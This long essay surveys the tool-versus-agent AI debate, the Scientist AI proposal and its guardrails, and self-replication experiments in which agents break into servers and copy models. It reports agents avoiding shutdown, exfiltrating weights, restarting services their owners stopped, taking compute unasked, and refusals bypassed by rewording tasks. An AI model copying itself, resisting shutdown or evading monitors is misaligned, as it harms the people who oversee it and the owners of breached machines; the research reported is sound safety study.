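The predictor seems about as safe as a capable system can be. It has no wants, because its training only rewarded good text. It keeps no memory between uses, and each step of its output involves no more than about ten seconds' worth of human thought. It does not know what day it is or what computer it is running on. Its owner starts it with a line describing a conversation with a smart, helpful, concise and truthful language model, then asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way, and this time the answer is a shell script, which is a list of commands for a computer to carry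 out. The script does three things:

1. It asks the model for ideas for getting paperclips, one per line.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code that would put the idea into practice.
3. It runs the code.

Every request begins with a note on the script's purpose, which is to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and on how to call the model again. The owner reads and understands the script and sees no sign of a hidden motive. The script relies only on the fact that language models can write simple programs, which a helpful expert might also use. The owner still doesn't want unknown code sending thousands of emails or placing a dozen orders, so they buy the paperclips online instead of running the script.

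Veedrac then considers other possible outcomes. The script might have crashed or sent the emails. In the worst version, one copy of the model infers from its instructions that it is part of a badly coordinated system, and proposes measuring the time left and passing that on to later copies. Another copy writes a new version of the main script to do this. The programs multiply and spread to every machine on the local network whose login command they can find in the computer's history. One branch starts keeping its results in a database, becomes better organised than the others and shuts them down. By the end, the system has taken over a cluster of computers and is improving itself, though it was started only to answer a question about stationery.

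By the definition used here, the non-agentic system becomes part of an agent when one of the programs it generates first feeds information about the results back into a request. Before the script runs, it is only text, and the model has already stopped. Running it lets the model's output take effect, because the third command executes whatever code comes back. Veedrac counts the script as an agent from then on. The stricter definition used here requires an agent to observe results and choose again, so the script is not quite an agent yet, because it never gives the model the results of its ideas. Once a generated program does this, the model is the part of the agent that chooses the next step, although nothing inside the model has changed.

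### How much of this is plausible?

The theorem prover's set Y of possible outputs contained only sequences of inference steps, but a language model's Y contains all text up to some length, including every program short enough to fit. Some of those programs would acquire computers if somebody ran them, although being in Y doesn't mean the model is likely to output them.

Veedrac thinks programs that act as agents become likely answers as models improve, because agents are an effective means to so many ends. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objected that most extremely optimised outputs are harmless. For example, measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous equipment, but the resulting number is harmless. Veedrac replied that a number is safe because it leaves so little room for anything else, while a book or a manufactured object leaves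 a great deal. This reply is reasonable, and it also applies to the theorem prover.

The paperclip question is a poor example of the general claim, though. Buying paperclips online was a good answer, and the script is better only if "better" means getting as many paperclips as possible, regardless of side effects. If the owner had asked for 5,000 paperclips for under $50, the model would have had much less reason to propose an agent.

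Another commenter asked why a text predictor with no conception of itself would work out that it was part of an agent. Veedrac answered that the requests contain this information, and that a predictor must take account of what a text describes to continue it competently. Ordinary agent loops have since borne out this part of the story, because they also rely on the model using a prompt that describes its task and tools.

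The story is less convincing about how capable the model would have to be. The script calls the model with a command name that Veedrac describes as a realistic fabrication. If no such command existed, the script would print an error message and stop. The script also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so even with the right command, the model would receive requests for code with the idea missing. A person could fix both problems in a minute, but a system that grows without help has to get many details right in a row. If it needs 20 pieces of code in a row to work, and each works 90% of the time, it succeeds 12% of the time. If each works 99% of the time, it succeeds 82% of the time.

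Veedrac answers that many branches run at once and only one has to survive. If 30 branches were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. But the branches all come from the same model and start from the same instructions, so they would share many of their mistakes, such as a wrong command name that stops all 30. Researchers can test how reliably real models manage long chains of this kind, and those tests are better evidence than a story.

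A commenter who thought the post read more like a story than an argument made a more basic criticism. The commenter denied that a system can plan every step in advance and need agency only to carry the steps out, because in practice one has to keep thinking while acting. Veedrac replied that the model in the story supplies one step at a time, on demand. The criticism is more damaging to Karnofsky, because a tool that has to deliver a complete plan before anything happens will do worse at difficult tasks than one that receives the result of each step. If the user keeps reporting results and asking what to do next, the user and the tool together form an agent loop, with the person as the slowest part.

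### The model or the Enter key

Veedrac attributes the danger to "optimality" rather than to the model or the agent. Optimality here means answers so good that they reach solutions nobody had in mind, and an agent is only the usual way of putting such answers into effect. In Veedrac's argument, if the owner forbids the model to call itself, its answer is to call a different model. If the owner wants only advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-replicating machines. If the owner sticks to existing technology, better computers result and somebody else uses them to build a dangerous AI. The last case applies to almost any technical progress, so it has little to do with question-answering systems in particular.

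It seems more useful to say that the harm requires both the text and its execution. The drug-design model's output also had to be acted on to have any effect, but that required a laboratory, suppliers and weeks of skilled work, while running the script takes a keystroke. The effects of running it depend partly on permissions. When a commenter asked how one branch could shut down the others, Veedrac explained that all the programs ran in the same permission space, where any of them could stop the rest. If the owner had run the script from an account with no network access and access to only one folder, the programs would have had to find a security hole before they could spread.

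None of this helps if people run such scripts with full access. A reader commented on the post that tech workers were already showing off programs that let GPT-3 operate a computer's command line. Veedrac did not think GPT-3 was dangerous enough for that to matter. Veedrac also didn't want readers to conclude only that they should avoid running a model's code, since text can affect the world in many other ways. The reader replied that somebody would build a tool to run the code at the press of a button.

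### Why people turn tools into agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this will nearly always happen, because agents are worth more money and learn better.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a model takes 2 seconds to choose a step and a person takes 30 seconds to approve it. An infinitely fast model would save only 6% of the time, while removing the person would make the process 16 times as fast. People can also reach a point where they add only delay. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of their human members, who sometimes misclicked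 with the mouse.

Gwern finds the Knight Capital disaster unsurprising because a fast trading firm cannot have many people checking its decisions. Human checks would put such a firm at a competitive disadvantage, but the automatic limit that Knight lacked would hardly have slowed normal trading, so competition does not rule out every safeguard.

Gwern's more ambitious argument is that agents learn better than tools. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a tool trained on recordings of random movements has almost no successes to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and try a slightly better one. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent at its best is at least as good as a tool, because it can always choose to only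 answer. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it ignores the harm from mistakes the agent makes while learning.

In the learning argument, "action" has a very wide meaning that includes a neural network's choice of which part of a photograph to examine or which examples to train on next. Neither choice lets the network rent a computer. So the learning argument gives developers a reason to use reinforcement learning, but only the economic argument gives them a reason to connect the resulting system to the world.

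### What developers did

For several years Karnofsky's prediction looked the better of the two. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT got most of their ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, and they answered each question and then waited for the next. In April 2023, West asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* whether anyone could judge which side of the old debate had been right. One reader thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become much more general than the tool camp expected but remained extremely non-agentic.

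That was already changing. A few days earlier, a developer had released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in an agent loop. It was essentially Veedrac's script with the feedback added. Many people ran it right away, well before there was a model that could do much with it, and it mostly got stuck repeating the same steps.

Companies then trained models to act as agents. In 2025 OpenAI released agents trained by reinforcement learning to browse the web and repair code, and its rivals sold similar products. By late 2026, agents that edit files and run commands are commonly sold. Gwern's economic argument has held up very well. The argument about learning has held up only in part, because models still get much of their general knowledge from text that people wrote, and reinforcement learning builds on that knowledge.

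These products keep Karnofsky's second step as a permission prompt. Many coding agents can display each command and wait for the user to approve it, and most let the user turn this off. Even when left on, the prompts may give less protection than the owner in Veedrac's story did. That owner read the script closely because it was a strange reply to a question about paperclips. A user who has already approved a hundred harmless commands has much less reason to read the next one.

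## Scientist AI: a proposal for capable AI that does not act

While AI companies were turning language models into agents, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, was arguing for a very capable system that would only answer questions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out the design and called it Scientist AI. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build an alternative to today's leading models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

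A Scientist AI would be general, unlike the theorem prover, and non-agentic, unlike the chatbot with tools, so it could help show whether general AI is dangerous without agency.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that people could lose control of a system only if it has all three. They would keep the intelligence, train the system to have no goals, and reduce its affordances to little more than stating probabilities.

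### Theories, questions and probabilities

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data and gives each one a weight. A theory gets more weight if it makes the data likely and less if it takes longer to write down, with each extra bit of length halving its starting weight. An inference machine then answers questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, it estimates

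P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data),

which is the average of what all the theories T predict, counting each according to its weight.

Suppose someone asks whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and there are only two theories. In the first, the chance of rain on New Year's Day is always 20%. In the second, the climate has warmed and the chance is now 40%. The second theory takes one more bit to write down, so the first starts with twice the weight. If it rained on four of the last ten New Year's Days, that record is about 2.8 times as likely under the second theory as under the first, so the weights become 41% for the first and 59% for the second. The predicted chance of rain is 0.41 × 20% + 0.59 × 40%, or about 32%.

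The system averages the predictions of different theories, so it does not have to choose one. This matters more when one theory predicts a disaster and an equally good one doesn't, because ordinary training can settle on either. A real system would have too many theories to add up, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

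The training data would also differ from a chatbot's. If a tourist board wrote that it never rains in Montreal in January, the data would record only that the board wrote this. The system would have to estimate whether the claim is true from everything else it had learned. Bengio and colleagues hope the system will then explain what people write instead of imitating them, since a system that imitates people may also pick up their wish to stay alive or their habit of lying.

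The inference machine keeps no memory between questions. The same question gets the same answer each time, unless its owners retrain it.

### Why it should not gather computers

More computing power would help a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues count this as a safety advantage, because extra computing brings the answers closer to the correct probabilities. The design keeps this benefit but tries to prevent the system from improving its score by using its answers to get more computers.

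*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that nothing in training reward a predictor for the effects of its answers, a property it calls consequence invariance. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 40%, but an answer of 90% would persuade LawZero to buy another thousand chips. Training would penalise the 90% by the same amount whether or not LawZero bought them. Engineers also could not save several versions and keep the one whose forecasts did best after release. They could add what happened after release to the data for a later training run, so old predictions might still influence new versions, but no run would reward a version for that influence.

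The design also removes most of the options. The inference machine can estimate how likely a plan is to obtain a data centre, but none of its outputs is a command to obtain one. Without memory, persistence is much harder because the system cannot detect that an attempt failed and try again. The channel is narrower than a chatbot's but still open, because people read the probabilities and sometimes the explanations. Conversion is unaffected, because an accurate answer about weapons would be as useful to an attacker as to anyone else.

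### Hidden goals

Training might produce a goal that nobody asked for. A theory could fit the data well and also contain an agent with plans of its own, and the system might give that theory a lot of weight. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that the plans would make the theory longer, which would lower its starting weight. Ten extra bits would cut that weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and planning a takeover would also use computing that the network needs for its predictions. The argument is reasonable, but the penalty may be smaller than it looks, because any theory of human writing has to describe agents anyway and a hidden agent could reuse much of that description. Bengio and colleagues say that the threat needs more research.

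The 2026 paper has a more formal argument. It considers predictors that are all equally far from the correct probabilities and asks what share of them are dangerous. Let R be the largest such share, at any level of error, among randomly initialised networks, and let C be the most that training can multiply it by. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

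Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many errors in the same direction. One harm they consider is a concentration of computing power, money or influence in a single actor, which could be the system itself. To bring that about reliably, the system would have to misclassify many harmful steps as safe. They also imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of predictors would wrongly pass any one message, and the errors were independent, the share that would pass all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

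Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice the errors would probably be far from independent. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might pass all 10,000 messages because of that single mistake, and 1% of predictors might well make the same mistake. The authors exclude harm from honest mistakes, so the theorem addresses deception much better than ignorance. They also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. A search could disprove an estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm the estimate.

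### Predictions that change what they predict

A system with no goals can still affect the world by making a forecast. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm, which they do as long as the published forecast is below 50%. A forecast of 50% or more starts a run on the bank, and the chance of failure rises to 90%. If f(q) is the chance of failure after someone publishes the forecast q, a correct forecast has to satisfy

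q = f(q).

If publishing a forecast affects whether a bank fails, a 5% chance of failure and a 90% chance could each prove correct once published. A system free to publish either would in effect determine whether the bank survives. Sometimes no forecast is correct. If a warning of heavy traffic keeps enough drivers at home, the roads are clear, but without a warning they fill up.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the AI to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the bank example, the answer is 5%, which remains correct after publication. In the traffic example, the AI predicts a high chance of a jam, which becomes wrong once drivers read the forecast and change their plans. Bengio and colleagues also suggest having a second copy of the system check whether publishing an answer would do harm.

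In the 2026 design, the system predicts the effect of its own forecast, and ordinary software around it then chooses among the forecasts that would come true. The software follows a rule, such as "prefer the safer outcome", so it is still choosing between outcomes. But engineers write the rule in advance, and other people can inspect it.

The problem is worse if a system's score depends on the accuracy of its forecasts over many years. Such a system would score higher if the world became more predictable, for example if a town were put under permanent curfew. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this by making the training score depend only on data that engineers have already collected.

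### Turning it into an agent

Anyone with access to Scientist AI can undo much of its design by using it in a loop that acts as an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next question.

The user does not have to ask for a plan. A Scientist AI could estimate a prover's chance of success on one machine and on ten, without regard to which the user prefers. The crude program described earlier, which picks the higher of two such numbers, would then rent the extra machines. Tool AI has long had this problem, and better calibration does not solve it, because accurate probabilities make such a program a better planner.

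Bengio and colleagues accept that asking the system for plans could bring back the dangers of agents, even without a reward. The system might find a plan that follows the wording of a safety rule but defeats its purpose. They still want it to propose the scientific experiments likely to reduce uncertainty the most, even though an experiment is a kind of action. They would have people carry out the experiments, leave any tampering out of the imagined scenario and check each proposal for harm. They rely on similar checks, security and law to deal with deliberate misuse.

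The formal argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of larger agents built on the predictor. The paper describes such agents as a direction of LawZero's current research. This research is not as inconsistent with the proposal as it sounds, because if people are going to build agents anyway, it is probably better to put the goals in code that people can read than to leave them in a neural network. But the research does mean that even LawZero does not expect to stop at a system that never acts.

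### Checking other systems' actions

Bengio and colleagues expect competitors to keep building agents for profit and military advantage, whatever LawZero does. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system can provide many of the same benefits. In the meantime, they would use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks another system's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones.

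The guardrail would list the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is too high. The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose the chatbot from the opening comparison tries to rent forty machines, and the harm to avoid is that its owner loses control of the account. If the guardrail estimates the chance of this at 0.1% without the rental and 2% with it, the rental raises the odds about twentyfold. A guardrail set to block any action that raises the odds at least tenfold would stop the rental.

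An agent that rented one machine at a time might evade a limit that applies to each action separately. If each of 1,000 actions raised the odds of harm by only 1%, and the effects compounded, the odds would end up about 21,000 times as high. A one-in-a-million risk would become about one in fifty, although no single action came near the limit. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole series of actions, but leave the details to future work.

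*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a system more powerful than the filter. The 2025 Scientist AI design already requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, but the paper questions why anyone would then use the untrusted system when a trustworthy one could do as much with similar resources. One answer is that people want a system that acts. Bengio and colleagues partly concede the point by suggesting that the best starting point for a safe agent may be a Scientist AI with goals and guardrails added. Guardrails also can't prevent harm from an agent whose owner doesn't install them.

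### Few results so far

There is very little experimental evidence for any of this. LawZero lists one experimental paper among its research, but it tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights and does not show that a Scientist AI would work. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals at one sentence and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers use one of the tested disturbances in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained.

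LawZero lists no figures for how accurately a Scientist AI answers questions or how many harmful actions it blocks. The 2026 paper contains theorems and arguments but no experiments. It states what the software that separates facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished method. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the techniques for weighing theories only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

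In the short term, LawZero would train an existing language model further to estimate harm and use it as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also suggest training an existing model with the Scientist AI objective and measuring whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. Either approach would be much cheaper than training a new model from scratch, but the existing model would already have learned from human writing in the way the full design is meant to avoid.

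## Chatbots with tools, tested on copying themselves

A chatbot with tools can issue commands that take effect and has a running record of which ones failed, both of which LawZero leaves out of its design. To test whether such a system could use these to gather computers and keep them, researchers usually study self-replication, in which a model copies its own weights and supporting software to another computer and runs there. Closing the rented account an agent runs in will stop it unless it has copied itself elsewhere, in which case somebody has to find every copy.

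In 2023 no language model came close to doing this. By the spring of 2026 several could, on easy targets and under instructions.

### The agents of 2023

In April 2023, within days of the release of Auto-GPT, an anonymous user gave the program goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality, and called the result ChaosGPT. It looked up the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested, tried to recruit a second language model, which declined, and posted on Twitter. It was harmless because it could do very little. But an AI can evidently get a dangerous goal from a user who types one in for fun, without any subtle flaw in its training.

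METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals, measured how little chatbots with tools could do toward copying themselves. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as four abilities: making money, turning money into computing power, installing itself on new machines, and changing approach when a strategy fails. The definition does not require a model to steal its own weights, since someone else might already have leaked them.

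The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks that they considered easier than replicating in the wild. The simplest was to find a password in a set of files. Harder ones included creating a Bitcoin wallet, renting a server and installing an older language model on it, and tricking a student who had agreed to take part into giving up a university login. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, and no agent completed any of the eight hardest tasks. One agent rented a large server and downloaded some relevant code but got no further.

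The agents could usually write a sensible plan, but when something went wrong they failed by repeating the same step, inventing a result or blaming the wrong cause. The agent that tried to get the student's login took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and repeatedly clicked the wrong part of a web host's sign-up form. Another agent had to make its own software restart after any failure. While testing its solution, it ran a command that would have shut the agent down if its software had really been running on that machine.

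Of the five requirements, these agents had options and a channel but almost no persistence. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to copy themselves, but would not say the same about the next generation of models.

### Testing the steps separately

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later split the problem into parts with its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, which has 20 families of tasks in four domains: obtaining resources, copying weights from where they are stored, deploying a model on new machines, and persisting there. The main result, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families.

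That scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of independent tries has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. One success may be enough for an agent that can retry unnoticed. But a failed attempt to open a bank account or log in to a server can alert somebody, and then the success rate on the first try matters more.

Separate scores also don't show how hard it is to complete all four domains in sequence. An agent that passed each domain 60% of the time would pass all four only 13% of the time if the results were independent.

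The later steps also seemed harder. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. The report tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI thought the leading models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

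### Copying with the door open

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence but made the first step easy. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents built on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, had copied themselves. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which were weaker than the leading closed ones.

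Pan, Dai and colleagues extended their test to 32 models a few months later in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). In each of ten trials, they gave an agent the login details for a second machine and told it to replicate itself there as a running instance. A trial counted as a success only if the copy answered a message and could run without the original. Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in seven trials out of ten, and another with only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a good home computer, succeeded in three.

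The researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the list of required software, so an agent had to notice the resulting errors and work out what was missing. The agents of 2023 failed at roughly this kind of problem.

But the title of the 2024 paper overstates what the experiments show. Both "machines" were isolated containers on one physical server. The agent's project folder already held scripts for starting the model, so the agent only had to find and run them, which is much easier than writing them. That may be why small open models did so well here while AISI still saw stronger ones struggle with deployment. The agent also already had the login to the second "machine", so the experiments left out most of the difficulty of getting another computer.

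### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed that advantage in its May 2026 experiment by requiring the agent to break into the target before it could copy anything there. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials.

In a typical run, one container held the agent and another held a web application with a security flaw. A single prompt named the target and told the agent to gain control of it, obtain a login and set up a working copy of the model and its software there. The prompt did not describe the flaw, and the agent received no further human help.

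The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four covered breaking in: finding the application, obtaining a login, using it, and having administrator rights. The other four covered copying: finding the model's files, getting the weights onto the target, starting the model, and receiving an answer from it. A run succeeded if it reached the final milestone.

The open models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not, because their weights are on their developers' servers. The researchers had them install the largest of the Qwen models instead. The table's last two columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

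| Model | Runs | Refusals | Gained administrator rights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 94% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 36% | 0% |
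| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 58% | 33% |

Even the oldest closed models nearly always broke in, but the models differed in how well they did the tedious work afterwards. GPT-5 gained administrator rights in 45 runs, transferred the weights in 20 and never started the model. Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator rights in 35 runs, transferred the weights in all 35, started the model in 34 and received an answer in 29. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so most of this improvement took nine months.

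The comparison between open and closed models is less reliable. Qwen3.6-27B scored 33% in 48 counted runs and GPT-5.4 scored 33% in 36, so few runs that the true rate for either could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The set-ups also differed. A closed model did the whole job in one session, while an open model broke in and then started a second agent to do the copying, because one session could run out of room for the growing text.

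Excluding refusals raises the success rate considerably for some models. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of runs when refusals are excluded, but in only 15% (12 of 82) when they count as failures. Excluding them is right for measuring ability, since a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. Refusals are also unreliable as a protection, because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. The largest Qwen model refused none of 114 runs against the second target in a series but 78% of runs against the third, and Air and colleagues suspect that the third target's name contributed.

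### Four machines in a row

A copy is much more worrying if it can make another copy. Air and colleagues first tested repeated copying one step at a time, by saving a machine that an agent had set up and using it as the attacker in the next round. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, against different targets.

They then tried a continuous chain, without containers, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, installed itself and started the copy, which did the same to the Finnish machine. The copy in Finland then did the same to the Indian machine. Each target had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it when the copy in India was ready to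 continue.

This shows a chain is possible, but not that it is likely. If the model succeeded at each step as often as it did against the first target, it would complete three steps in a row about one time in 27. An agent that gets several tries at each step would succeed much more often.

The prompt included an instruction to start a second agent and the command for doing so. The second agent's instructions were to copy the original prompt to the new machine and run it there. So the chain continued because a person had written instructions for continuing it, as in an ordinary worm. The model itself found and used flaws that nobody had described to it, and got a large piece of software running on somebody else's machine.

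The targets were very weak. Each had a single, easily exploited flaw and no defensive software. Each also exposed a working login, which real web applications rarely do, and that login had administrator rights. The agent knew where its target was and could count on finding suitable processors there. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the test would probably be finding servers with such processors that the agent could reach and break into. Only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have these processors.

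They are more pessimistic about what would happen after that. Making one copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. A copy might be noticed sooner, because it would be using some of its victim's most expensive processors, which somebody is usually waiting to use. But large model files and busy processors look normal in a company that works with AI.

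Opus 4.6's 81% success rate shows that a closed model can be very good at spreading an open one, but it does not show that Claude can replicate itself. The copy Opus installs is Qwen, a weaker system, and closing an Anthropic account would still stop Opus. Agents don't need to steal Qwen's weights, because they are free, and the agents sometimes skipped the transfer and downloaded them from a public website without anyone suggesting it.

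### Tests since May 2026

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) moved the test from single targets to an isolated network of varied computers, where researchers released an agent from one machine. Individual agents often bungled their attacks, but the worm as a whole did well because it had no single point of failure and its copies kept returning to the difficult machines until an attack worked.

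*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives figures for an experiment that matches this one. In fifteen seven-day runs on a network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached as many as seven generations. It read public security notices and exploited three flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. The Morris worm could use only the methods of attack its author gave it, which capped N, the number of machines it could infect. An agent that learns new methods from published notices can raise N by itself.

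The design also partly avoids the shortage of good processors, since infected machines that have them can run the model for copies elsewhere. But this network was deliberately vulnerable, and the worm did not hide itself. Patching, cancelling stolen logins and disconnecting machines would still have stopped it from spreading.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked in October whether a model could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model, also succeeded in a simplified test of the whole process. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices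 on an isolated network in four of five runs and seven in the other. However, like Opus 4.6, it was installing a model weaker than itself, in this case one with 8 billion parameters. Passing notes from one generation to the next about what had gone wrong and how to fix it raised the success rate of installations from 45% to as much as 84%.

Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives two reasons for caution. First, the test left an entry point with no password on each device, so Zhou and Freeman treat its results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Second, speed is a problem. The researchers linked 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, an agent that writes 500 tokens before each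 action would take 21 minutes per action, and a day and a half for a job of 100 actions.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to be slow, taking days to double in number, but hard to shut down. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps separately but make mistakes when they combine them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026. Much smaller models still make absurd mistakes. Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on his home computer and gave it a list of three devices to control, and it chose a fourth, a garage light that does not exist.

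The strongest models in Palisade's table date from February and March 2026, and both companies have since released much better ones. The best models now would probably score above 81% on the same easy targets. Results on easy targets become less informative as they approach 100%, and a defended network with someone monitoring it would be a far more useful test.

### Ability and inclination

All of these experiments tested whether a model can copy itself when somebody wants it to. Kinniment and colleagues stated that they were testing ability, not inclination. When an agent wrote "I cannot complete this task", a member of staff replaced the sentence with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the agent continue. This happened ten times in the run against the student. One agent's standing prompt said that its ultimate goal was to gain and keep control of as many resources as possible.

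A criminal who releases an AI worm tells it to spread, so the model needs no inclination of its own, and the only obstacle is that it might refuse. If the model is open, the criminal can train it further to remove those refusals. A chatbot that spread without anyone's instruction would need some reason of its own, and there is less evidence for that. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025.

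Researchers have set up situations in which models made such attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which Claude 3 Opus took an opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent copied itself after finding signs, while working on something else, that people meant to shut it down. In another of their scenarios, the agent avoided shutdown after they had told it to, so that result is again about ability.

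Copying that arises during ordinary operations may matter more. Air and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues, who in 2025 gave agents control of a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. This result is hard to interpret, because a competent human engineer would also start more copies of an overloaded service. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harder version, in which an automated process regularly shuts down some of the running services to free resources for other uses. An agent that restarts them is overriding a decision by the system's owners to protect its assigned task.

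This agent resembles the theorem prover in the thought experiment more closely than a worm does, because more copies would help it do its job and it has a command to start one. Whether it stops at a quota depends on how much it was trained to prioritize the quota over the job. At least one agent, ROME, has taken computing power during training without being told to.

### Replication in the developers' safety policies

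The large developers once treated replication as a warning sign. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do, at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards called ASL-3. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that does not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

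Under its framework, OpenAI tracks only dangers that meet several tests, including that the harm is severe, measurable and hard to undo, and it lists replication among those that do not yet qualify. Anthropic's checkpoint called for closer evaluation instead of automatic safeguards. Both changes probably reflect the view that a copy does no great harm merely by existing, so a company should watch for what copies could do, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Anthropic's trigger also had less practical effect once the company put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because of biological risks, since a second reason to apply them would have changed little.

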